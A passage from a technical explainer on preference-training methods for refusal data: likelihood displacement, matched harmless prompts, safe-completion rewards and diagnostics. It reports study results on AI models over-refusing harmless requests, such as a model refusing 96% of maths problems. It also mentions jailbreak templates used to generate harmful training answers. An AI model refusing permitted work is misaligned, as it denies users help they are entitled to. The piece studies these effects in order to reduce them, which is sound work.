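The researchers tested TAB-PO on extracting structured records from text, a task in which a correct and an incorrect record often differ by a single label. They built rejected records by changing a label or a link, deleting a record or adding a false one. Experts had curated 40% of the pairs, and the rest imitated mistakes that the SFT model made on validation data. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciERC, a collection of scientific texts. F1 combines how many of the correct items a model finds with how many of its items are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100:

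| Training | F1, relations between entities | F1, mentions of the same entity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.55 | 40.24 |
| DPO | 51.06 | 40.64 |
| DPO-Positive | 51.04 | 41.06 |
| TAB-PO | 56.63 | 46.24 |

Across two datasets and models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, TAB-PO beat the best competing preference method in 39 of 42 comparisons. Among the token-level methods, this is the most relevant success for minimal pairs, because the rejected records differ from the preferred ones in a few tokens. But records have a fixed format and one correct label, while a safe answer can take many forms. A low-probability token in a free-form answer may only mean that the model would phrase the same advice differently, and TAB-PO would still train it towards the exact wording in the data.

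### Masking frequent words

In September 2026, Saini and colleagues proposed the method that takes the least compute. They count tokens in 4,000 training pairs and mask every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the answers. For Llama 3, this removes 50 types from the score. The same mask applies to both answers throughout training.

The researchers tested whether frequent words carry information about preferences by giving a reward model only parts of each answer. The model agreed with human preferences 51.7% of the time when given only the frequent tokens, which is close to chance. Agreement was 61.4% with the frequent tokens removed, compared with 56.7% with the same number of random tokens removed and 67.8% for complete answers.

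Training with the mask raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.43% to 53.06%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 49.72% to 52.78%. On the Llama model, only one of the three thresholds helped. Masking about 25 types gave 48.15% and masking about 100 gave 42.70%, both worse than plain DPO. A developer would therefore need to tune the threshold again for each new dataset.

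The method is risky for minimal pairs because the edit may consist of frequent words. The Llama 3 list includes "you", "can", "it" and "as", which leaves only "take" and "usual" in the unsafe phrase "you can take it as usual". At the first point where the two painkiller answers differ, training would push "talk" up but no longer push "you" down.

The digits 1 to 4 are on the list, so if a safe answer recommends 2 tablets and an unsafe one recommends 4, neither number counts towards the score. Any remaining training signal would have to come from later words that both answers share. But the list also includes the token that marks the end of an answer, so the mask might reduce the rambling that Lai and colleagues observed.

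### What a text comparison can miss

Searching for common text takes little compute, but it works well only if the unsafe part of an answer is also the part that differs. Suppose the rejected painkiller answer leaves out the warning and goes straight from headaches to doses. All its words also appear in the safe answer, so TD-DPO penalises none of them at double strength. The model's mistake was to write "Adults" where the warning should begin, but the search marks "Adults" as shared and halves its penalty. Masking the shared words would remove the penalty completely.

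Meaning can also depend on words that did not change. "You can take it as usual" is dangerous only because the shared text before it mentions three or more drinks a day. Masking leaves that condition in the context, so the model can still learn the connection, but a score based only on wording can't identify which shared words make the edit unsafe. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) instead prompts the original model to judge which answer is better and derives each token's weight from the model's attention to it during that judgment. Such weights could pick out an unedited word, provided the model recognizes why the answer is unsafe.

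More precise weights also take more compute. Dutulescu and colleagues needed about 63 GPU-hours to compute gradient weights for their dataset, compared with 40 for one training run, although later runs can reuse the weights. The weights are based on the model before preference training and don't change as it trains.

These experiments covered short therapy replies, academic and coding benchmarks, structured records and general chat. None measured whether models refuse harmful requests or answer harmless ones. Their methods could backfire on refusals. For example, a rater might prefer a detailed refusal to "I can't help with that". The two answers share almost no words, so TD-DPO would mark nearly all of the shorter one as edited and push against it twice as hard as plain DPO, although both answers are appropriate. Gradient weights might protect the rejected refusal if the model represents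 the two refusals similarly, but this is untested.

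## How to design refusal data

Changing the loss or token weights doesn't change the pairs in a dataset. A developer who builds safety data chooses the prompts and both answers, so they can avoid some of the conflict before training starts.

### What each kind of pair teaches

The two requests about crushing paracetamol and the question about headaches illustrate four kinds of pair:

| Pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What a wider margin rewards |
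|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal over harmful compliance | Declines to explain how to drug a father in secret | Explains how | Refusing this request |
| Help over a needless refusal | Helps with a father who can't swallow tablets | "I can't help with that" | Answering this request |
| One refusal over another | Declines the secret request and says why | "I can't help with that" | A style of refusing |
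| Safe over near-identical unsafe | Tells heavy drinkers to talk to a doctor | Tells heavy drinkers to take the drug as usual | One sentence of advice |

Most refusal data consists of pairs in which a refusal is preferred to harmful compliance. If a dataset contains only such pairs, refusing is always right, and a model can reach a low loss by refusing everything. Adding pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to a needless refusal corrects this, because refusing is wrong on those prompts.

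Pairs that contrast a refusal with a compliant answer teach the model little about what makes an answer dangerous, because the two usually differ from the first word and the model can succeed by choosing the right opening. Pairs of nearly identical answers address this problem. They suit questions the model should answer, but where a single sentence can make the answer dangerous.

A preference pair made of two refusals teaches a model only how to refuse, and in the SORRY-Bench experiment, training mostly on such pairs made two models refuse far less. A developer who wants fuller refusals can instead use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good examples, which doesn't train the model against any refusal. Zhao and colleagues' SFT run used no rejected answers and still made Llama-3-8B much more resistant to prefilling attacks.

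### NVIDIA's recipe

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model with 31.6 billion parameters, describes safety data built from the first two kinds of pair. For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer is safe and the rejected one is harmful. NVIDIA got the harmful answers either by wrapping the prompt in a jailbreak template (text designed to get around a model's safety training) or by asking directly and keeping the outputs that a moderation classifier flagged. For a safe prompt, the preferred answer is an ordinary reply that passed the classifier, and the rejected one is a refusal, which NVIDIA got by using a template that makes a model refuse.

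Five open models wrote candidates for every prompt. After filtering, NVIDIA picked one preferred and one rejected answer at random. If all five models contributed equally, about 80% of the pairs would contain answers from two different models, so most pairs should share little wording. But the answers also differ in length and style, and the preference label doesn't distinguish these differences from the difference in safety.

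The recipe is less relevant to DPO than it looks, because NVIDIA used the pairs to train a reward model. This model takes a conversation and two candidate answers as input, reasons about them, scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. Its training reward depends on how close these numbers are to the labels. Because the answers are input, training changes the probability of the judgement, not of either answer. The reward model doesn't write refusals, so training it can't make Nemotron refuse less often.

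The problem could recur in the next stage, when the reward model scores 16 of Nemotron's own answers per prompt. If two answers have equal helpfulness scores, NVIDIA breaks the tie by adding $3.5 - r$ to one score and subtracting it from the other, where $r$ is the ranking. If rankings are whole numbers, $r$ is never 3.5, so two equally good refusals end up at least one point apart in that comparison. NVIDIA compares each answer with two others, placing it first in one comparison and second in the other, and averages its two scores. This offsets any advantage from coming first, but not a consistent preference for one style of refusal. When all 16 answers refuse, training would then favour some refusals over others, though this is an inference from the formula and not a measured effect.

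NVIDIA tried DPO on a related fault, in which a model calls tools it doesn't have. The model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,000 maths and science problems. In one part of the data, any answer with such a call became the rejected one. The researchers added an SFT term and trained for only 50 steps. On GPQA, the rate of these calls fell from 8.33% to 0.7%, while accuracy rose from 65.15% to 69.19%. Pairs that contrast a fault with its absence can therefore work well under DPO, at least with an SFT term and a short run. NVIDIA didn't use DPO to train the released model because reinforcement learning had worked about as well.

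### When a refusal wins on one prompt and loses on another

Training a text model directly on data like NVIDIA's also risks pushing the probability of the same words up on one prompt and down on another. For example, "I can't help with that" might be correctly labeled as the preferred answer to the request to secretly drug a father and as the rejected answer to the request about a father who can't swallow tablets.

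Razin and colleagues derive the effect for answers of one token. Take a prompt $x$ with preferred token $y^+$, and another pair in the dataset with prompt $\tilde x$, preferred token $\tilde y^+$ and rejected token $\tilde y^-$. The other pair changes the log-probability of $y^+$ on prompt $x$ at a rate proportional to $\alpha\,\langle h_x, h_{\tilde x}\rangle$, where $h_x$ and $h_{\tilde x}$ are the hidden states of the two prompts and

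$$\alpha = \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^+] - \mathbb{1}[y^+ = \tilde y^-] + \pi(\tilde y^- \mid x) - \pi(\tilde y^+ \mid x).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A negative $\alpha$ means the other pair lowers the preferred token, since the inner product is almost always positive.

Suppose "Sorry" opens a refusal, "Unfortunately" opens a differently worded one, and "Sure" opens a compliant answer. On a harmful prompt, one model gives them probabilities of 80%, 5% and 10%, so it usually refuses. Another gives them 30%, 5% and 60%, so it usually complies. The table shows how other pairs affect "Sorry" on that prompt:

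| Other pair in the dataset | $\alpha$, model usually refuses | $\alpha$, model usually complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, Sorry preferred to Sure | +0.30 | +1.30 |
| Harmless prompt, Sure preferred to Sorry | −0.30 | −1.30 |
| Harmless prompt, Sure preferred to Unfortunately | −0.05 | −0.55 |

For prompts with equal inner products and margins, a harmless pair that rejects "Sorry" exactly cancels the effect of a harmful pair. The conflict is strongest where refusals are still rare, which is where developers most need to increase them. It also grows with the inner product, so it should be worst for matched prompts because their wording is similar.

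Refusals don't have to fall as a result, because the harmful prompt's own pair also pushes "Sorry" up. Suppose a matched harmless prompt has a hidden state of the same length, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and both pairs have the same margin. The harmless pair then cancels 90% of the upward push that comes from training the output vectors. Two such harmless prompts for one harmful prompt would make this part of the push negative, until their margins grew and their influence faded. A dataset with many more harmless prompts than harmful ones is therefore riskier than a balanced one.

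Training can also avoid the conflict by moving the two prompts' hidden states apart, so the model can refuse one prompt and answer the other. In the theorem, each prompt's hidden state can move independently, but in a real network the same layers produce both, so similar prompts are harder to separate. Refusals are also whole sentences, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Matched prompts

Leaving out harmless look-alikes would avoid the conflict, but training would then do little to teach the model to distinguish them from harmful requests. Three studies measured how much matched prompts help, but they relied mainly on SFT, so no refusal served as a rejected answer. Their results therefore don't show whether these prompts are safe to use in DPO pairs.

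Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama-3 8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests a model should decline because they are unsafe, incomplete or impossible to fulfil. They then added about 1,000 contrast examples, answerable requests that resemble the ones to refuse. In some runs the model also learned to begin each reply with a refusal token, a special marker that shows whether it will refuse or answer.

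| Training data | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| With refusals | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| With refusals and the token | 99.5% | 32.9% |
| With refusals and contrast examples | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| With refusals, contrast examples and the token | 99.5% | 13.3% |

Including one contrast example for every ten refusals cut over-refusal by more than 40% without reducing safety. The token reduced over-refusal only when the data included contrast examples. But without the token, contrast examples lowered refusals of incomplete requests from 92.4% to 86.6%.

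After training, developers can also adjust how readily the model refuses by changing the threshold on the token's probability. When Jain and colleagues made the model refuse whenever this probability exceeded 10%, it refused every unsafe request but also 22.8% of the look-alikes.

In a smaller experiment, a model was trained to decline questions about events it couldn't know about. With 2,000 such refusals and no contrast examples, the model also began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding one answerable question about a dated event for each refusal prevented this.

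#### How close the match should be

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains "Can you help me" and "create a video", and SFT on a refusal teaches the model to associate these phrases with refusing too. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training request while keeping everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests before SFT on refusals alone and all of them afterwards.

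They then used 248 of the cleaned-up requests, with helpful answers, as the harmless half of the training data. The comparison run used about 22,000 generic instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama 3 model. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so "not refused" includes any answer without those phrases.

| Test | Before SFT | Generic examples | Trigger-matched examples |
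|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused, Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths refused, GSM8K | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused, JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused, OR-Bench | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful requests not refused, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

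The matched examples prevented much of the over-refusal with about a ninetieth as much harmless data, but more harmful requests also got past the model. According to the paper's text, over-refusal fell below the original model's level, but in these results it is higher on every test. The pattern was similar with reinforcement learning, where refusals of the JailbreakBench look-alikes rose from 10% to 67% with generic data and to 18% with matched data. The share of HEx-PHI requests that got past the model was 0.3% with generic data and 9.7% with matched data.

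The generic run is an unusually weak baseline, since a model that declines 96% of school maths problems has hardly learned when to refuse. Rewording the 248 examples is a better test of matching. When Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o drop one detail from each example, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, and freer rewriting raised them to 60.3%. The share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model did not refuse fell from 8.0% to 3.5% with the dropped detail and to 4.2% with freer rewriting. Close matches therefore reduce over-refusal more, but they also weaken refusals slightly.

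#### Separating the prompts first

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, change how the model represents prompts before they teach it to refuse. Their method, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about killing a Python process. It trains the early and middle layers to give prompts from the same group similar hidden states and prompts from different groups dissimilar ones, with more weight on prompts the model confuses. The later layers stay frozen. They then run ordinary SFT on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. DCR contrasts only prompts, so no answer is preferred or rejected.

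The researchers compared DCR with the same SFT alone, and with SFT on data that included the XSTest prompts:

| Measure | Model | SFT | SFT with look-alikes | DCR, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes refused, OR-Bench | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 31% | 17% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 41% | 41% | 15% |
| Safe answers to harmful prompts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 77% | 81% |
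| | Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Quality, win rate against SFT | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.0% | 50.1% | 51.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 49.9% | 45.8% |
| | Llama-3-8B | 50.0% | 49.7% | 46.0% |

DCR cut over-refusal by roughly half or more on the two larger models and left safety almost unchanged. It did even better on XSTest, but the training data included those prompts. Answer quality fell on both larger models, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, dropped from 45% to 39%.

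Adding look-alikes to the SFT data had little effect in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Even on the XSTest prompts themselves, Llama-3-8B's rate of helpful answers rose only from 79% to 84%. The amount of data can't explain the difference from Jain and colleagues' result, because Lu's group used one look-alike for every four refusals, a higher ratio than the one to ten in Jain's. A more likely reason is that Lu's group took its look-alikes and harmful prompts from separate collections, whereas Jain's group took both from one dataset and Xue's group derived each harmless example from a harmful one. Look-alikes seem to help more when they match the dataset's own harmful prompts than when they are sensitive-sounding questions in general.

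DCR might also reduce the conflict between DPO pairs, since two prompts with a smaller inner product influence each other less. Nobody has tested DCR with DPO in the work described here.

### Scoring the answer instead of the decision to refuse

Matched prompts teach a model to judge the request, which users can disguise. OpenAI's o3 model gave full details when asked a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused when a slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same information. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, present this as a weakness of training models either to comply fully or to refuse. Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to judge the content of the answer.

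Training starts with SFT on three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, one reward model scores the answer's safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

To take invented numbers for the request to drug a father in secret, full instructions might score $1 \times 0 = 0$, a bare refusal $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, and a refusal that explains the danger and suggests talking to a pharmacist $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The reward therefore ranks one refusal above another, as the SORRY-Bench pairs did. But here the model keeps writing new answers, and any seriously harmful one scores zero, so the reward would fall if harmful compliance replaced refusals.

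OpenAI's researchers tested the method on two models with the same architecture, training data and amount of safety training, which differed only in the kind of safety training. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 real user prompts about illegal behaviour:

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% |
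| Average safety rating, 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 |
| Judged more helpful than the other model's answer | 30% | 53% |

Answers with the lowest safety rating became a third less common. Safety improved only slightly overall, but helpfulness improved without making answers less safe.

An AI grader's scores showed the same overall pattern on about 9,000 prompts. Safety improved most on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and fell slightly on openly malicious requests about illegal acts. OpenAI's Yuan and colleagues think the added failures were mostly minor. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because a bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training was about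 half a point more helpful.

This approach suits the painkiller question because the unsafe answer would get a low safety score however good its other sentences were. It depends on the grader detecting one bad sentence in an otherwise sound answer, an ability the comparison did not test separately. The researchers also did not report the probabilities of individual answers, so the experiment is evidence that the method affects behaviour but does not show whether displacement occurred.

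### Design choices for near-identical answers

Some precautions have direct experimental support, while others only follow from the theory of how shared wording affects training:

| Choice | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pair refusals with real compliance | Tested with DPO | Refusals did not fall on two models |
| Add closely matched harmless prompts | Tested with SFT and reinforcement learning | Less over-refusal in three studies |
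| Penalise only part of the unsafe answer | Tested together with other changes | Better resistance to attacks |
| Put the edit last | Inferred | Theory, and short sentiment answers on GPT-2 small |
| Cut the shared ending | Inferred | Same theory |
| Rewrite the shared ending | Inferred | Same theory, but a related test found no benefit |
| Vary refusal wording | Inferred | Theorem for one-token answers |

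A refusal needs to be paired with a rejected answer that does what the user asked. A model that refuses almost everything won't produce one, so NVIDIA used jailbreak templates to get compliant answers, and Zhao and colleagues trained a copy of the model to comply. The model being trained may assign such answers very low probability, which makes the squeezing effect more likely. However, the human-labelled SORRY-Bench answers also came from other models, and the trained model still refused. If no compliant answer is available, SFT on the refusal is safer than ranking it against another refusal.

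One option is to push down only part of the unsafe answer. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that pushing down a whole harmful answer can penalise its harmless text while other harmful wordings stay likely. At each step, their method picks the tokens in the rejected answer whose probability has risen most, or fallen least, relative to the reference model. It pushes down those tokens and the model's most likely alternatives at the same positions. Across five models and seven attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns, the attacks succeeded 28.98% of the time on average, compared with 52.81% for earlier methods. The method also reweights the safe answer and penalises large gradients, so these results don't isolate the effect of selecting tokens.

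Using this method on minimal pairs carries a risk. It selects words by how much their probability changes, not by how harmful they are, so it could pick words from the dosing sentence. Some of the likely alternatives to "you can take it as usual" are safe, and the method would make those less likely too. For the painkiller pair, a developer would do better to mark the dangerous phrase by hand.

Moving the alcohol warning to the end of the painkiller answer avoids the drop in probability that the theory predicts for shared words after the edit, though the probability of the opening words can still drift. The warning's position also affects what the model learns to write, and a developer may not want every warning at the end, where readers can miss it. None of the safety experiments compared the same pairs with the edit in different places.

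**The shared ending.** If the warning has to stay in the middle, a developer can cut both answers off after it, which removes the dosing sentence from the comparison. The loss must also exclude the end-of-answer token, or the shortened examples would include a signal about stopping after the warning. Some complete answers elsewhere in the training data would keep the model trained to finish its answers.

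Rewriting the ending of one answer also reduces the exact overlap, but it adds differences unrelated to safety. In Lai and colleagues' therapy experiment, freely rewritten pairs led to about as much repetition as minimally edited ones. Cutting therefore looks better than rewriting, though no study has compared them.

**Varied refusals.** In the one-token example, rejecting "Unfortunately" on a harmless prompt suppressed "Sorry" much less than rejecting "Sorry" itself. But if all the preferred refusals use one wording and all the rejected ones use another, the model could reduce the loss on harmless prompts by avoiding "Unfortunately" while still refusing them with "Sorry". Drawing both groups of refusals from the same varied pool makes this shortcut harder, because no single phrase distinguishes correct refusals from incorrect ones.

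## How to detect that both answers are being suppressed

Much of the advice on designing pairs is based on theory, so a developer who trains on near-identical answers should measure whether both become less likely. The training loss alone can't show this. Some warning signs appear in the dataset, some in the log-probabilities during training, and others only in the trained model's outputs.

### The CHES score

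Before training, a developer can estimate which pairs are most likely to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues derived a score for this purpose, centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), and used a version of it to filter refusal pairs. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the preferred answer's tokens, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

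$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2.$$

A higher CHES score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The formula resembles the gradient entanglement condition, which says that the preferred answer's probability falls when $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. CHES uses sums of hidden states instead of gradients, so it needs only one forward pass over the data.

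This replacement simplifies the full theorem, in which a coefficient between −2 and 2 multiplies each inner product of two hidden states. The researchers set all of these coefficients to 1 because, on average, over 69% of them were positive in the three models and two datasets they checked.

Longer answers have more hidden states to add up. The length-normalised version therefore uses the averages $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ instead of the sums:

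$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \langle \bar h^+, \bar h^-\rangle - \|\bar h^+\|^2.$$

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows how the versions differ. Suppose the preferred answer has two tokens with hidden states (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their sum is (2, 1), which has a squared norm of 5. The table compares this answer with three possible rejected answers:

| Rejected answer | Hidden states | Sum | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
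|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | (1, 0), (1.5, 1) | (2.5, 1) | +1 | +0.25 |
| Different | (1, 0), (0, −1) | (1, −1) | −4 | −1 |
| Different and six times as long | Both of the above, six times each | (6, −6) | +1 | −1 |

The near-copy and the long, different answer have the same CHES score, and only the length-normalised score distinguishes them. Length affects the CHES score in real models too. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden states of different answers were positive, so extra tokens in the rejected answer usually raise the score.

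### How well CHES predicted displacement

Razin and colleagues tested the score on a random sample of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They ranked the pairs by score and took 512 from each of five places in the ranking: the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. They trained a fresh copy of the model with DPO on each group, for one pass of 16 updates, and averaged the results over three runs.

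The five groups followed the predicted order on every model. Preferred answers in the highest-scoring group lost a lot of probability, while those in the lowest-scoring group gained some. The researchers found the same pattern on AlpacaFarm, a second preference dataset, and with IPO in place of DPO. Ranking the pairs by edit distance or by the inner product of the two answers' final hidden states did not predict displacement.

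Length may explain part of this success. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer. In one about braiding hair, the preferred answer had 268 tokens and the rejected one 564, while in a low-scoring pair about crab bisque, the lengths were 508 and 16. A longer rejected answer gives DPO more tokens to push down, which could lower the preferred answer's probability even if the two answers are not especially similar. The researchers did not try ranking by length alone, and they used the version of CHES without length normalisation in this test. The normalised version worked in the refusal experiment, but that experiment was much smaller.

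Minimal pairs score close to 0, because two identical answers always score 0. If many rejected answers in a dataset are long, ordinary pairs can easily score higher than the painkiller pair. Length normalisation helps because no pair can score above 0 when its two average hidden states have equal norms, so near-copies should rank near the top.

CHES also doesn't depend on an answer's last token, because each hidden state comes before the token it predicts. Any two one-token answers to the same prompt therefore have a CHES score of 0, even though training on such pairs caused displacement in several models.

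Even when the score is low, the preferred answer can fall a lot relative to the growth in the margin. With every coefficient set to 1, the margin grows at a rate proportional to $\|H^+ - H^-\|^2$, which in the example is 0.25 for the near-copy and 65 for the long answer. The preferred answer falls at the same rate in both cases, so for each unit of margin it loses 4 with the near-copy and only about 0.015 with the long answer. Because DPO continues to widen the margin until it is large, the near-copy is far more dangerous than its score alone would indicate. For minimal pairs, dividing CHES by $\|H^+ - H^-\|^2$ may be more informative, but Razin and colleagues did not test this ratio. The ratio also depends on setting every coefficient to 1, which is least accurate at the edit, where the coefficient for two competing tokens is often negative.

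### The disagreement over edit distance

Pal's group found that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement, and Saini and colleagues still describe DPO-Positive as a remedy particularly for such pairs. In the UltraFeedback test, however, edit distance did not predict displacement. The two results may conflict, depending on how close the closest pairs in that test were.

Razin and colleagues do not report the edit distances. Their closest group held 512 of 5,000 pairs, about a tenth of the sample. Models wrote UltraFeedback's answers separately, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair share little wording on average. The closest tenth could include some near-copies, such as short answers to multiple-choice questions, but it is unlikely to consist mainly of long answers that differ in one sentence.

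The test shows that edit distance is a poor way to rank ordinary preference data. It probably contained very few one-sentence edits, so those could still be harmful. The sentiment experiment on GPT-2 small showed that even among minimal pairs, edit distance alone is too crude to predict the outcome. A small edit distance is a good reason to inspect a pair more closely, starting with the words that come after the edit.

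### Counting pairs and locating edits

One simpler check for refusal data needs no theory of hidden states. A developer can label every answer as a refusal or as compliance and count the pairs in which both answers have the same label. The model's refusal rate is not a reliable substitute for this count, because models tend to treat the same prompt the same way each time, which produces more same-label pairs than the average rate suggests. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts. If each answer were an independent draw at that rate, about 55% of the pairs would contain two refusals, but the actual share was over 70%.

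For edited answers, a program can compare the two texts token by token and mark where they differ. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to train models on minimally corrected versions of their own failed attempts. If the attempt is ABCD and the correction is AXCZ, the comparison marks B and D as removed and X and Z as added. A cancels out of the margin, but C doesn't cancel exactly because it comes after an edit.

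In their data, shared tokens after the first edit accounted for only 5–6% of the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Training can still make those tokens much less likely in both answers. If their combined log-probability falls by 10 in one answer and 11 in the other, the gap changes by only 1.

Once the shared ending is marked, the developer can also compare its log-probability under the reference model after the safe wording and after the unsafe one, to see whether the theory predicts a loss or a gain.

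### Following both log-probabilities during training

Many training reports include only the loss, the margin or the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, known as reward accuracy. For example, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, monitored DPO's reward accuracy. They start from the hypothesis that DPO reorders a model's answers while leaving their overall distribution mostly stable. Reward accuracy can't test this, because it can reach 100% while the probabilities of both answers in every pair collapse.

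Recording the two log-probabilities separately gives much more information:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What it means | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The two wordings are moving apart as intended | Whether other unsafe wordings remain common |
| Falls | Falls further | Likelihood displacement | Which words fell, and what the model writes instead |
| Rises further | Rises | The unsafe wording has also become more likely | The strength of any SFT term |
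| Falls | Rises, or falls less | The margin has shrunk | Labels, step size and conflicting pairs |

In the last pattern, the pair's margin shrinks. A small enough step on one pair can't shrink that pair's margin, so either the steps are too large or training on other pairs is shrinking it.

A dataset-wide average can hide these patterns. If one preferred answer rises by 10 and another falls by 12, the average drops by only 1. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* avoids this by measuring every preferred answer at several checkpoints. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, nearly all the summaries that fell in the first pass kept falling under DPO. On Qwen2-0.5B with UltraFeedback, only 35.57% of the answers that fell in the first pass kept falling through the fourth under DPO, compared with 1.64% under SquaredPO. An early fall is therefore a reason to keep measuring, though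 it may reverse.

Results can also vary between runs. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, the preferred answers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by 48.1 on average across three runs, with a standard deviation of 22.1, compared with 5.3 for Gemma-2B-IT. A difference of 20 between two single runs on the Llama model could easily be due to chance.

### Splitting the change into shared and edited words

When both answers fall, the next step is to add up the change separately for the opening, the edited words and the shared ending. The following invented figures describe two training runs on the painkiller pair. In both, the safe answer falls by 15 and the unsafe one by 33, as in the earlier example:

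| Part of the answer | Run 1, safe | Run 1, unsafe | Run 2, safe | Run 2, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | −4 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| Edited words | +1 | −14 | −12 | −29 |
| Shared ending | −12 | −15 | −2 | −3 |
| Whole answer | −15 | −33 | −15 | −33 |

Both runs have a margin of 18 and the same loss. In run 1, the model has become more likely to write "talk to a doctor before taking it" after the shared opening. Most of the damage is in the dosing sentence, which may now be garbled, missing or worded differently. In run 2, that warning has become about 160,000 times less likely after the same opening. The model may be giving the warning in other words, or it may have stopped giving it.

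The developer should also look at the change per token, because a drop of 12 spread over 25 words is milder than the same drop over seven. The end-of-answer token is worth tracking separately, since DPO lowered the probability of stopping in the therapy study. It also helps to track a few answers outside the pair: the same warning in other words, an answer that leaves alcohol out, and a refusal. If the reworded warning gains probability while the original loses it, the displacement is more likely to be benign.

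*Cliff Tokens* (2026) studies tokens that trigger failures in mathematical reasoning and compares their probabilities before and after DPO at more than 100 held-out positions per model. Training lowered the probability of these tokens where the model had been uncertain. Where the model had given the token a probability of 99.9%, no version of the training changed that probability by more than 0.24 percentage points. A developer could use the same method to check whether an unsafe phrase has become less likely at the point where the model used to write it.

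### Sorting the trained model's answers

Log-probabilities can't settle whether the model has become less safe, as the filtered run on SORRY-Bench showed. The developer therefore has to sample answers to new prompts and sort them by what they do:

| Prompt | Safe | Unsafe | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: how to drug a father in secret | Declines, or offers only safe help | Explains how | Incoherent or off topic |
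| Harmless: whether paracetamol helps a headache | Answers and warns heavy drinkers | Tells heavy drinkers to take it as usual | Leaves out the warning, refuses or rambles |

The third category is essential, because displacement can move probability to answers that resemble neither side of the pair. Suppose a developer samples answers to the headache question and gets these invented results:

| Answer | Before training | After training |
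|---|---|---|
| Safe | 74% | 45% |
| Unsafe | 20% | 10% |
| Other | 6% | 45% |

After training, heavy drinkers get the warning less than half the time, down from about three quarters. Two other measures would, on their own, suggest that training had worked. The rate of unsafe answers halved, and the ratio of safe to unsafe answers rose from 3.7 to 4.5.

Sorting the "other" answers by type helps in choosing a remedy, because different failures call for different ones. If most are refusals, the model may have become more likely to refuse in general, in which case it should also refuse harmful prompts more often. If most give the dose but omit alcohol, the model has probably learned to avoid the subject of alcohol altogether. If most ramble, that suggests a problem with the end-of-answer token.

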